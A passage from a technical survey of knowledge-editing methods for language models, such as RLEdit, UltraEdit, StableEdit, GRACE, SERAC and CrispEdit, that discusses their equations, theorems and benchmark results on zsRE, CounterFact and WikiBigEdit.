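If λ is small, including the same edit twice now moves the value only about as far as including it once. The formula is the same as MEMIT's, except that the trained network supplies the wanted changes in value and a size penalty λI replaces the preserved-key matrix λC. Given the network's proposed changes, Δ is provably the best compromise by this measure. But the equation contains no preserved keys, so protection for other facts depends on what the network has learned and on keeping the change small.

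The equation didn't make MALMEN stable over long sequences. In the 8,000-edit test on Llama-3-8B, its efficacy was 10% on zsRE and close to zero on FEVER.

### Training over whole sequences

RLEdit trains the editor on models it has already edited. It works through a whole sequence of examples without undoing any edits, adds up the losses and only then updates the editor. The loss at each step covers the current fact and a number of recent ones, counting older facts less. It also penalises large changes to the model's weights and differences from the original model's answers to unrelated prompts. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with weight changes as actions and the negative loss as the reward, but they train the editor by back-propagating the summed loss.

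In the 8,000-edit test, RLEdit reached 89.4% efficacy on zsRE and 95.3% on FEVER. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the zsRE result in *UltraEdit*, with 20,000 edits on the chat version of the model. But Yang, Fu and colleagues measured only 24.2% efficacy after fewer than 1,000 edits in the FisherEdit experiments.

| RLEdit on Llama-3-8B | Dataset | Edits | Efficacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
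| Li, Jiang and colleagues | FEVER | 8,000 | 95.3 |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | zsRE | 8,000 | 89.4 |
| Gu and colleagues | zsRE | 20,000 | 91.3 |
| *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* | CounterFact | 3,000 | 65.3 |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | CounterFact | 975 | 24.2 |

Yang, Fu and colleagues put every CounterFact prompt into the model's chat format and made the edits in batches of 100. They used the dataset's lenient scoring, which should have made success easier. The dataset can't explain the whole gap, because RLEdit did much better on CounterFact in the fine-tuning comparison, even with free generation.

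RLEdit's edits probably had almost no effect, judging by its specificity of 75.6%. A ruined model scores about 50% on everything under this scoring, as MEND did in the same comparison. RLEdit's scores were instead close to those of GRACE, which leaves the original weights alone and had 21.8% efficacy and 78.1% specificity. RLEdit's editor may have had too little training or been trained on prompts in a different format. This is a guess, because Yang, Fu and colleagues list the settings for their own method but not the data used to train RLEdit's editor.

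Too little training is a plausible explanation because trained editors need a lot of data. Li, Ji and colleagues found that RLEdit did better on longer sequences, which in the usual setup also supply more training examples. When they cut MALMEN's training to a single batch of examples, its performance dropped sharply. Their editor, EMSEdit, gets more from scarce data by taking several gradient steps per edit. Two steps usually worked best, and too many made performance collapse. EMSEdit also replaces the KL penalty on unrelated answers, which took 43% of the training time in their sequential tests, with a penalty on the size of the weight change. This makes training faster, but the new penalty doesn't directly measure the effect on other answers.

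*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that chooses which layers to change for each edit. The paper reports that this method improves on RLEdit by an average of 8.48% while changing only half of the layers.

### An editor without a trained network

UltraEdit keeps MALMEN's least-squares equation but removes the network. For each edit, it takes the key k and the error signal g at the answer's position. It normalises each entry of these vectors using a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, giving k̃ and g̃. The target change in value is −η|k̃|²g̃, where η is a fixed step size. UltraEdit then combines the batch by solving the least-squares equation with λ = 1.

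After 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, UltraEdit's efficacy was 90.1%, about a point below RLEdit's, but it was 13 points higher than RLEdit's on Mistral-7B and 5 points higher on GPT-J. UltraEdit needs no training data and can edit a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. These results suggest that RLEdit's network contributes less than the normalization and the linear equation, which both methods share. But UltraEdit too did poorly in the FisherEdit comparison, with 52.4% efficacy and 46.8% specificity on Llama-3-8B.

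When Gu and colleagues removed the normalization, average efficacy on three models fell from 84.5% to 36.15%. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), who analyse this step in their ICML paper *More Edits, More Stable*, report a similar drop and call it a collapse, but by their figures the same three models also average 36.15% before any edit. In their test on Mistral-7B, all four directly comparable scores are also within 0.03 points of the unedited model's. Without normalization, the edits therefore did almost nothing, probably because the raw gradients were too small for the fixed step size. These tests don't show whether a larger step would have worked.

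In a more informative test, Gu and colleagues kept the normalization but stopped updating its running statistics. Efficacy fell to 1.1%, far below that of the unedited models. Normalizing with outdated statistics is harmful, so they have to be updated as the model changes.

Gu and colleagues also justify UltraEdit theoretically, arguing that normalization turns the covariance of the old keys into roughly the identity matrix, which would make UltraEdit's equation equivalent to MEMIT's. But rescaling each entry separately doesn't remove correlations between entries, and the running figures come from the edits rather than from a sample of preserved text. UltraEdit's equation also uses the original keys, not the normalized ones. So the size penalty can't stand in for MEMIT's preserved keys in the way they claim.

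### What the normalization theorem proves

Ma and colleagues prove a theorem about edits whose error signals share an average direction μ. Each edit pushes the weights partly the same way, and these pushes add up over thousands of edits. Subtracting a running estimate m of μ removes most of the shared push, leaving the part specific to each edit and a remnant from the estimation error μ − m.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

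- The edits in every batch are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The error signals change smoothly with the weights, have a bounded average squared length and vary to some extent in every direction.
- The mean and covariance of the error signals drift ever more slowly, with the drift at step t shrinking faster than 1/t.
- The fourth moments of two quantities in the update formula are finite, which excludes very heavy tails.

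Under these conditions, the remnant shrinks towards zero as the estimate of the mean improves. The expected squared size of each weight change stays below a constant. For two different steps, the expected inner product of the weight changes approaches a term that depends on how strongly the edits' specific directions are correlated. If the edits are unrelated, this term is close to zero, so the changes are nearly orthogonal on average. The results also hold when a shallow network processes the normalised signals, as in RLEdit.

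The assumption that the drift shrinks is the weakest part. Ma and colleagues describe stable weight changes keeping the drift small, which in turn keeps the changes stable. But the theorem proves only that each change is bounded, and bounded changes can cause the same amount of drift at every step. Ma and colleagues can't observe the true mean, so they show instead that their running estimates settle. A running average over t equal batches always settles, even if the true mean keeps moving, because a new batch moves the average by only 1/t of the difference between the batch's mean and the previous average.

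The conclusions also cover only part of the problem of forgetting. A limit on each step doesn't limit the total. For example, 10,000 orthogonal changes of equal size add up to a change 100 times the size of one. Orthogonal weight changes can also interfere with each other. Suppose one edit adds a matrix with the rows (1,1) and (0,0), and the next adds one with the rows (0,0) and (1,1). These matrices are orthogonal, but the second changes the value of the key (1,1) by (0,2). The theorem also doesn't cover whether the edited model gives the new answer.

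Measurements agree with these conclusions. Over 20,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, consecutive weight changes stayed close to orthogonal with normalization but were far from orthogonal without it. On Llama-3-8B, the size of each change stayed bounded with normalization, while AlphaEdit's changes grew steadily.

Ma and colleagues ran the second half of an edit sequence with and without the first half, and found that the later edits worked better after the earlier ones. The analysis also explains this odd result, because the earlier edits supply data for the running estimates and so make them more accurate when the later edits begin.

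Their editor, StableEdit, therefore makes some warm-up edits before the real sequence. Instead of rescaling each entry of the error signals separately, it applies full whitening, which also removes correlations between entries. The table shows efficacy and specificity in percent after 20,000 zsRE edits.

| Method | Trained network | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 44.5 / 48.1 | 36.8 / 38.9 | 27.2 / 27.3 |
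| MEND | yes | 3.3 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 0.2 |
| MALMEN | yes | 1.2 / 0 | 3.9 / 0.3 | 0 / 0 |
| RLEdit | yes | 71.6 / 30.7 | 91.1 / 41.4 | 72.7 / 21.8 |
| UltraEdit | no | 85.3 / 47.4 | 90.1 / 49.5 | 78.0 / 27.1 |
| StableEdit | no | 87.4 / 50.3 | 90.6 / 48.2 | 82.1 / 31.5 |

StableEdit's lead over UltraEdit is usually a few points. After 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a larger dataset, its efficacy on Llama-3-8B was 72.4%, compared with 69.0% for UltraEdit. The warm-up edits don't need to resemble the real ones. Replacing them with medical facts changed the scores by an average of only 0.43 points.

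Some of the specificity scores are higher than the unedited model's. A model that kept all its unrelated answers couldn't get more of them right, so this score measures how many are correct, not how many stayed the same. Thousands of question-and-answer edits probably also teach the model the format of the test.

RLEdit's scores again differed between research groups. After 20,000 FEVER edits to GPT-J, Ma and colleagues measured 97.3% efficacy, whereas Gu and colleagues had measured 14.3%.

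### Training an editor to carry a fact to its consequences

The outer loop can reward any behaviour that its test questions cover. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) replaces MEND's paraphrases with questions about consequences of the new fact. It also lets the editor learn from plain sentences and change more layers.

The test uses short stories about invented people and companies. One says that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The edited model then has to name the currency of the country where he was born. It could already give the currency of the United States before the edit, so it only has to combine this with the new fact. The editor was trained on 4,000 such stories. In some test questions, the real-world entities (such as countries), the relations (such as "currency of") or both were absent from its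 training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B after single edits.

| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more training | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
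| Story placed in the prompt, no edit | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

The choice of outer-loop questions accounted for most of the difference. In a version that edited only five layers, switching these questions back to paraphrases lowered accuracy on familiar questions from 56.7% to 10.6%.

The larger editor had 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edited, and trained on 30,000 stories. It became almost perfect on familiar entities and relations, but its score improved by only 0.1 points when both were new. The unedited model correctly answered 91% of the underlying questions, such as what currency the United States uses, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure. In about half of cases, it could also combine the facts when the story was in its prompt. The editor seems to have learned mostly how to connect new facts to the entities and relations in its training.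 The dataset has only 189 entities and 38 relations, so a much more varied one might teach a more general skill.

PropMEND also improved results on the ripple-effects benchmark of Cohen and colleagues. For consequences whose answer doesn't appear in the edited statement, accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 9.2% to 22.4%, compared with 12.7% for MEMIT. Putting the statement in the prompt also gave 22.4%. Liu and colleagues tested only single edits and short answers, and in preliminary tests the edited models got worse at writing longer answers.

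## Edits kept outside the model's weights

If a correction is stored outside the weights, the output is guaranteed to be exactly the original model's whenever the correction's trigger doesn't fire. But the trigger has to fire on every paraphrase and consequence of the new fact and on nothing else, and no theorem guarantees that it will. In recent comparisons, the best results came from the simplest design, which retrieves the correction as text and puts it in the prompt.

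### Three designs

GRACE, from Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, adds a table to one layer of the model. It makes an edit in three steps:

1. Run the model on the edit prompt and save the vector that enters the chosen layer at the prompt's last token. This is the entry's key.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token.
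3. Store the key and the value with a default radius.

For each new prompt, GRACE finds the closest key. If the prompt falls within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as usual. When a new edit lands near an existing entry with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius instead of adding another entry. When the answers differ, it adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. With these rules, GRACE stored 1,000 zsRE edits to a small T5 model in 137 entries.

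*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A trained classifier estimates the probability that a new prompt falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least one half, the prompt and that edit go to a small side model trained to answer as if the edit were true. Otherwise the original model answers. Training the classifier and side model requires example edits but not access to the model being edited, so one editor can serve several models.

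Retrieval needs no side model. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) proposes a retrieval method called selective contextual reasoning (SCR), which involves no training. SCR searches the stored statements for those closest to the question, then asks the language model whether they are relevant. If they are, the model answers with the statements in its prompt. If not, it answers the question without them.

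### When the trigger is silent

Let f(x) be the original model's output for the prompt x, and g(x) the output when a stored correction is used. The edited system returns g(x) if the trigger fires on x and f(x) if it doesn't. For SERAC and SCR, the second case needs no further proof, because the original model receives the original prompt. With GRACE, the layer's output is unchanged when the trigger doesn't fire, so nothing after that layer changes either.

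This guarantee applies to the whole model, for any number of edits and however nonlinear the later layers are. An exact null-space edit gives the same result only for texts whose keys are all weighted sums of preserved keys. Deleting the stored entries also restores the original model exactly.

The share of outputs that change is therefore at most the share of prompts on which the trigger fires. An operator can find an upper limit on the side effects by counting how often the trigger fires on unrelated prompts, without comparing any answers.

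Exactness depends on the construction. In one version described by Sutton and colleagues, a detector for the edit prompt overwrites an existing unit of the network, so the model lacks the original unit even when the detector is inactive. On GPT-J this lowered accuracy on a short science test from 48.9% to 48.4%, and setting the unit to zero without adding an edit had the same effect. A second version puts the detectors in an added block of ReLU units, which output exactly zero when inactive.

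### A radius too small and a radius too large

In the 2×2 example, the edit has the key (1, 1), a paraphrase has the key (1, 0.5) and an unrelated subject has the key (1, 0.9). If GRACE used these vectors, no radius would trigger the edit for the paraphrase but not for the unrelated subject, because the unrelated key is closer to the edit's key. With a radius of 0.05, the edit would trigger for neither, so the paraphrase would keep the old answer, while with a radius of 0.6 it would trigger for both, so the unrelated subject would get the new answer too.

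Hartvigsen and colleagues tried initial radii of 0.1 and 3.0 in sequences of 3,000 edits. The small radius preserved the model's original performance best, but most edits needed their own entry and worked less well on unseen rewordings. The large radius did better on rewordings but interfered more with other questions.

Tests show both kinds of failure. After 381 GRACE edits to a model that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic, accuracy on the original documents was 81%, down from 99%. Since the weights hadn't changed, false alarms must have caused the whole loss. Ren and colleagues found that GRACE missed paraphrases. After a sequence of zsRE edits, it got 38% of the edit prompts right but only 3% of their paraphrases, the same percentage as the unedited model.

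The consequences of an edit are even harder to handle. If an edit changes the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID, the second-to-last pandemic should become swine flu. A larger radius wouldn't help with a question about the second-to-last pandemic, because the stored value leads to the answer "COVID".

### How often an unrelated prompt fires the trigger

Sutton and colleagues bound the false-alarm rate of a detector that works on vectors normalised to length one. The detector fires on a prompt with vector x if x·τ ≥ 1 − θ, where τ is the edit prompt's vector. With θ = 0.005, the setting in their experiments, x must lie within about six degrees of τ. This is equivalent to a distance of at most 0.1, so the bound also covers a GRACE entry with a fixed radius if the vectors are normalised.

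The bound uses a measure of how spread out the vectors are. Draw two prompts independently from a distribution D, and call their vectors x and y. The intrinsic dimension at a threshold δ is

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ).

For unit vectors, ⟨x − y, y⟩ equals x·y − 1, so the formula converts the probability that two random prompts have similar vectors into a dimension, which is higher when such pairs are rarer. The constants make n equal to d for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball when δ = 0.

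The theorem states that a random prompt from D fires the detector with probability at most

2^(−(1 + n(D, δ))/2), where δ = 2θ(θ − 2).

The proof compares two prompts:

1. Let p be the probability that one random prompt fires the detector. Two independent prompts then both fire it with probability p².
2. If both fire it, each vector is within the angle arccos(1 − θ) of τ, so the angle between them is at most twice that.
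3. Therefore x·y ≥ 2(1 − θ)² − 1, which is the same as ⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ.
4. So p² is at most the probability in the definition of n, which equals 2^(−(1+n)). Taking the square root gives the bound.

The proof assumes a fixed edit prompt, a θ between 0 and 1, and test prompts drawn independently of the edit. The only thing it uses from the network is the normalised vectors.

In layer 18 of GPT-J, Sutton and colleagues measured a dimension of 16.7 for their added block and 13.9 for the vectors that GRACE uses, although each vector has 4,096 entries. If these figures apply at the detector's threshold, the bounds are about 0.2% and 0.6%. Each bound covers one detector and one vector, and adding up the bounds for 1,000 edits gives more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. The measured rates were far lower, and none of 1,000 detectors fired on any of roughly 9,000 varied texts in either Llama-3-8B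 or GPT-J.

The bound is also an average over D. Questions about a close neighbour of the edited subject are rare in ordinary text, so a detector could fire on all of them and still satisfy the bound. The theorem also doesn't cover paraphrases. Sutton and colleagues designed each edit to change the answer to a single prompt and didn't measure generalization. Raising θ would let the detector fire on more paraphrases, but it would also lower the dimension and weaken the bound.

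### Whether a model's own vectors can serve as keys

GRACE and ROME both rely on the model's internal vectors to recognise a fact. Yan and colleagues argue that these vectors can't be both stable across phrasings and specific to one fact. Let β = qᵀC⁻¹k be the whitened similarity between the edit key k and another key q. For their simplified model with a single attention layer, they derive two limits:

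- For every paraphrase, β must be at least a/(A|v|), where a is the change in score needed to overturn the old answer and give the new one a clear lead.
- For every unrelated prompt, |β| must be at most b/(B|v|), where b is the lead of that prompt's own answer over the new one.

Here |v| is the length of the new value, and A and B measure how strongly the rest of the model turns values into scores. A longer value lowers both limits by the same factor, so strengthening an edit until it works on distant paraphrases also lowers the limit for unrelated prompts. Only better keys can satisfy both limits.

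The evidence that a model's own keys fail comes from measurements of real keys, which changed with rewording and sometimes resembled the keys of unrelated subjects. The two limits don't prove that these keys must fail. A prompt that exceeds the second limit may still keep its answer, because that limit comes from a worst-case inequality.

The proposed remedy, REP, puts a small trained adapter in front of the edited matrix. For each token, a gate controls whether the adapter moves the key towards the edit key. Training uses rewordings of the subject in different contexts, and a penalty keeps the edit key itself in place.

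Adding REP to ROME on Llama-2-7B raised the success rate from 61.0% to 88.0% on reworded subjects seen in training and from 62.6% to 75.5% on unseen ones. Locality fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. The gap between seen and unseen rewordings suggests that the adapter partly memorises phrasings. Yan and colleagues tested only single edits. Because REP works together with a weight edit, closing its gate doesn't restore the original model's output.

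### A classifier as the trigger

SERAC's classifier compares texts rather than the edited model's vectors, so its errors are easy to separate from the side model's. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on ordinary rewordings and on harder questions, such as true-or-false questions about the edited fact. The classifier recognised 98.5% of the rewordings but only 85.5% of the harder questions. When given the right edit, the side model answered 98.7% of the harder questions correctly, so the classifier was the weaker component.

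In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly ignored only 70.6% of the claims that resembled an edit but didn't depend on it. Such a claim may differ from the edit only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths instead of 111,000. False alarms can cause errors because the side model contains little information beyond the edits. In the question-answering test, the side model correctly answered only 12% of ordinary unrelated questions and 4% of unrelated questions that resembled an edit.

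SERAC did much better than the weight editors of its time. After ten simultaneous edits to a T5 model with 770 million weights, it answered 91% of the questions within the edits' scope correctly and changed 3% of the answers outside it. MEND answered 48% correctly and changed 26%.

### A theorem about weak directions

Ren and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to avoid weight edits. They collect a layer's output vectors for n prompts, centre them, and split them into perpendicular directions with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The typical size of the signal along direction i is σᵢ/√n. If an edit changes the output by cᵢ along that direction, the relative change is

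Rᵢ = √n |cᵢ| / σᵢ.

Ren and colleagues' theorem states that a change of size ε in the weakest direction has a relative size of √n ε/σ_min, and that equal changes are relatively larger in weaker directions. Both statements follow by substitution into the definition. The theorem doesn't show that an edit changes the weak directions much or that such a change affects any answer. If the usual signal is 0.001 and an edit adds 0.01, the relative change is ten, but the next layer receives a change of only 0.01. Ren and colleagues write that the result concerns relative fragility, not semantic importance.

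The claim that very weak directions exist is empirical. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 128 million times the smallest. If the computation used ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding errors alone could produce values that small. In the listed layers from 5 to 25, the effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry a substantial signal, was still 76% to 80% of the maximum.

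Ren and colleagues also compared the relative changes with editing performance over a sequence of edits. The rank correlation with efficacy was −0.96 for MEMIT, −0.86 for ROME and −0.77 for WISE, but an insignificant −0.20 for AlphaEdit. These correlations are weak evidence that disturbances cause failures, because both tend to increase with the number of edits. The theorem would also apply to any other change in a layer's output, including the values that GRACE inserts.

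### Retrieval against weight editing

The experiments of Ren and colleagues are more informative than their theorem. They tested nine methods that change weights or add trained ones, as well as GRACE and SCR, on four chat and reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and ran further checks on two larger models. A 72-billion-weight model judged the freely generated answers. The table gives results on zsRE, in percent, for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 after sequential editing.

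| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| WISE | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.2 |

GRACE and SCR lost none of the unedited model's locality score, which was only 15.5%, while AlphaEdit lost about half of it. SCR still led with single edits, averaging 56.6% against 26.0% for MEND, the best weight editor, so accumulated edits don't explain its whole lead. SCR also did best in nearly all the tests with events, which involve several related facts at once.

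Ren and colleagues conclude that weight editing consistently damages core abilities, but AlphaEdit is an exception in their results. After 100 edits, models edited with ROME had close to zero accuracy on mathematics problems, while those edited with AlphaEdit stayed close to the original model's accuracy and sometimes slightly exceeded it.

The comparison also leaves out the strongest weight editors. Its plain fine-tuning baseline was FT-L, an older variant that scores near zero even when it trains on all the facts together. LocFT-BF had nearly perfect efficacy on zsRE and might match SCR on that measure, but nobody has shown that it matches SCR's portability. Three of the five researchers who ran the comparison also designed SCR, so independent tests are important.

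### Half a million real changes

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of 506,035 questions about facts that were added or changed in the Wikidata database between February and July 2024. Five models with 7 to 8 billion weights got about 82% of the questions wrong before editing.

ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model. A simple retrieval system looked up the two closest stored questions and their answers. It stayed nearly perfect on the original questions through all eight batches of updates, and scored 78.6% on reworded questions and 66.2% on questions written in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective.

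Newer weight editors have narrowed the gap. Models edited with UltraEdit and StableEdit still answered most edit prompts correctly after 500,000 edits from the same dataset, so the early collapse came from the methods that Thede and colleagues tested rather than from a limit on all weight editing. In their tests, ordinary fine-tuning of small added matrices also beat the specialised editors, and averaging the results of successive training rounds made the fine-tuning more stable.

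### What retrieval costs

Weight edits don't slow a model's answers, but stored edits usually do. GRACE made a small T5 model 1.32 times slower, and the delay stayed constant while its table grew to about 4,500 entries. SERAC raised the response time from 87 to 92 milliseconds when the original model answered, but cut it to 31 when the smaller side model did. In the WikiBigEdit tests, retrieval at most doubled the response time after all the updates. SCR also needs time to prompt the model to check whether the retrieved text is relevant.

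Missed retrievals are a bigger problem for questions that combine facts. Suppose the memory contains the facts that the podcast was named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A question about who makes the device that gave the podcast its name doesn't contain the word "iPod", so a similarity search can easily miss the second fact. Thede and colleagues found that their system retrieved both necessary facts for only 10% of such questions. Even when it did, the models answered hardly better than with the first fact alone. Accuracy on rewordings of older facts also declined as the memory filled with similar entries.

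Finally, the model may ignore the retrieved text and answer from its weights. Mitchell and colleagues tested this by keeping SERAC's classifier but giving the retrieved edit to the original T5 model instead of the side model. Success fell from 98.6% to 48.7% on ordinary questions and from 91.3% to 27.8% on the harder set. That T5 model had learned to answer questions without supporting text. Current chat models use their prompts much better, as SCR's 90% efficacy shows, but neither Ren and colleagues nor Thede and colleagues report how often a model retrieves the right fact and still gives the old answer.

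## Protections that carry over from one method to another

Most methods that edit weights compute the same kind of product, in which one matrix protects old knowledge. Researchers can often reuse that matrix in another method, but the proof doesn't always carry over. An exact null-space projection keeps its guarantee in gradient training. CrispEdit and LOKI, two editors from 2026, project onto larger spaces and so lose that guarantee.

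### One formula for four methods

For one fact and one weight matrix, the change is

Δ = abᵀM.

The vector a determines what the edit adds to the output, b determines which keys it responds to, and M is the protecting matrix. For any key q, the edit adds a(bᵀMq) to the value. If Mq = 0, the edit has no effect on q, whatever a and b are. Otherwise M can only make the number bᵀMq smaller.

| Method | Output side, a | Input side, b | Protecting matrix, M |
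|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, one step | error signal, −ηg | key k | identity |
| ROME | residual r | key k | C⁻¹/(kᵀC⁻¹k) |
| AlphaEdit | residual r | key k | P(K_pK_pᵀP + kkᵀP + βI)⁻¹ |
| MEND | transformed error signal, −αg̃ | transformed key k̃ | identity |

MEND uses the identity matrix, which protects nothing, so any protection has to come from the two vectors its network produces. Multiplying MEND's change by AlphaEdit's P would leave the values of the preserved keys unchanged, however the network was trained. But a network trained without P might rely on directions that P removes. UltraEdit, the editor of Gu and colleagues, also fits the formula. Its matrix contains only the keys of the current batch, so it separates those edits from each other but does not protect older knowledge.

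A prompt with several tokens, or a batch of facts, needs a sum of products like the one in the formula. If an editor changes several layers, a matrix M computed from the old keys may protect the wrong keys in the later layers. DiKE multiplies the change on the left instead of the right, and FisherEdit gives each weight its own penalty, so neither has a matrix M of this kind. The formula also doesn't apply to stored edits.

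### Many gradient steps

Training takes many steps, and the error signal g changes at each one because it depends on all the later layers. The keys don't change if training alters only W, since they come from earlier layers. Suppose every step uses the same M, and let K contain the keys of the training prompts. After any number of steps, the total change is AKᵀM for some matrix A. The nonlinear layers affect only A, so two of the earlier proofs survive:

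- If M is an exact null-space projector P, then PK₀ = 0 and therefore ΔK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit's guarantee holds for fine-tuning too.
- If M = C⁻¹, the result does the least damage of all changes that have the same effect on the training keys. Any other such change is Δ + N with NK = 0. Its damage is ‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖NK₀‖² plus twice the trace of ΔCNᵀ, and ΔCNᵀ = AKᵀNᵀ = A(NK)ᵀ = 0.

In the 2×2 example, multiplying each step by C⁻¹ makes gradient descent approach ROME's edit, which lowers the damage from 5 to 3.2.

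Both proofs need plain gradient steps, because Adam's rescaling can undo a projection. Suppose a preserved key is (1,2), so the projected gradient has a row proportional to (2,−1). A step that keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries moves this row by (1,−1) and changes the key's value by −1. The optimiser therefore has to project after rescaling.

### CrispEdit and flat directions

AlphaEdit tries to keep a layer's output the same, but a user only notices if the model's predictions change. CrispEdit, the method of Ikram and colleagues, therefore looks for weight changes that lower the loss on the new facts while keeping predictions on a sample of ordinary text nearly the same. They turn this aim into a quadratic constraint in four steps:

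1. Let δ be the change in all the trained weights, written as one long vector. A Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss on the ordinary text as approximately hᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, where h is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.
2. At a minimum of this loss, h would be zero and only the quadratic term would remain. But developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum.
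3. CrispEdit therefore measures the change with a Bregman divergence, D = ℓ(f) − ℓ(f₀) − ∇ℓ(f₀)ᵀ(f − f₀), where ℓ is the loss and f₀ and f are the output scores before and after the edit. The last term removes the linear part.
4. For a small change, f − f₀ ≈ Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. This gives D ≈ ½(Jδ)ᵀQ(Jδ), where Q is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the scores.

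Averaged over the sample, the constraint is

½δᵀGδ ≤ ε,

where G is the average of JᵀQJ, known as the Gauss-Newton Hessian. With the usual cross-entropy loss, D is exactly the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which token is correct. FisherEdit's penalty approximates the same quantity.

A direction δ is flat if Gδ = 0. For a single layer, this flat subspace provably contains AlphaEdit's exact null space. If Δk = 0 for every preserved key, the layer's outputs don't change, so the first-order change Jδ in the final scores is zero for every text. Then δᵀGδ = 0, and because G has no negative eigenvalues, Gδ = 0.

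The reverse can fail if the later layers are insensitive to some change in the layer's output, or if the model gives one token nearly all the probability, which makes Q close to zero. Texts that the model predicts with near certainty therefore hardly restrict the edit. The proposition compares exact null spaces on the same texts, but in practice neither editor uses an exact null space.

### What the larger space costs

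The extra freedom makes the protection approximate. An exact null-space edit preserves outputs exactly, whatever its size, whereas CrispEdit's condition makes only the second-order approximation of the divergence zero. Suppose the later layers turn a value h into a score of h², and h is 0 for some ordinary text. The slope at 0 is zero, so changing h counts as flat. Raising h by 0.1 raises the score by only 0.01, but raising it by 2 raises the score by 4. The loss can change even in the second-order approximation, because it includes the term that the divergence subtracts.

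For one edited matrix of 59 million weights in Llama-3-8B, G would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries. To make the method practical, CrispEdit uses a technique called K-FAC, which approximates G with two much smaller matrices that together have about 222 million entries. The first is the average of kkᵀ over the keys, which is ROME's matrix C divided by the number of keys. The second is the average of ggᵀ over the gradients at the edited matrix's output. It provides an estimate of which parts of the output matter, which C lacks.

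In the 2×2 example, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Suppose the gradient matrix has 1 and 0.1, so that predictions depend mainly on the first coordinate of the output. The estimated curvature of each weight is the product of the two relevant entries:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 4 | 1 |
| Second row | 0.4 | 0.1 |

CrispEdit blocks the directions of highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, often 90%. Here it would block the first row and leave the second free, so training could reach the second row (1,1). By ROME's measure this is the most damaging of the exact edits compared earlier, but it changes the coordinate that matters less. However, K-FAC treats keys and gradients as independent, so it can miss a text with a similar key whose answer depends on the second coordinate.

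Because the remaining directions aren't completely flat, the estimated divergence can be as large as half the highest remaining curvature times |δ|². CrispEdit's training procedure doesn't check that this estimate stays below ε. It also projects the gradient before Adam rescales it, so the steps may leave the flat subspace.

### CrispEdit's results

Ikram and colleagues first tested the idea on a small image classifier, for which they could compute the full Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. Projections based on the Hessian, on G and on K-FAC all gave a similar trade-off between accuracy on clothing and retained accuracy on digits. A projection based only on the keys did worse.

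They then made 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training one matrix in each of five layers. The edited model generated answers freely, prompted either with a short instruction to answer the question or with the question alone, and a language model judged the answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages. Adam-NSCL is an older method that trains with gradients projected away from the main directions of the keys.

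| Method | Efficacy with instruction | Efficacy, bare question | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 39.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| CrispEdit, in sequence | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 |

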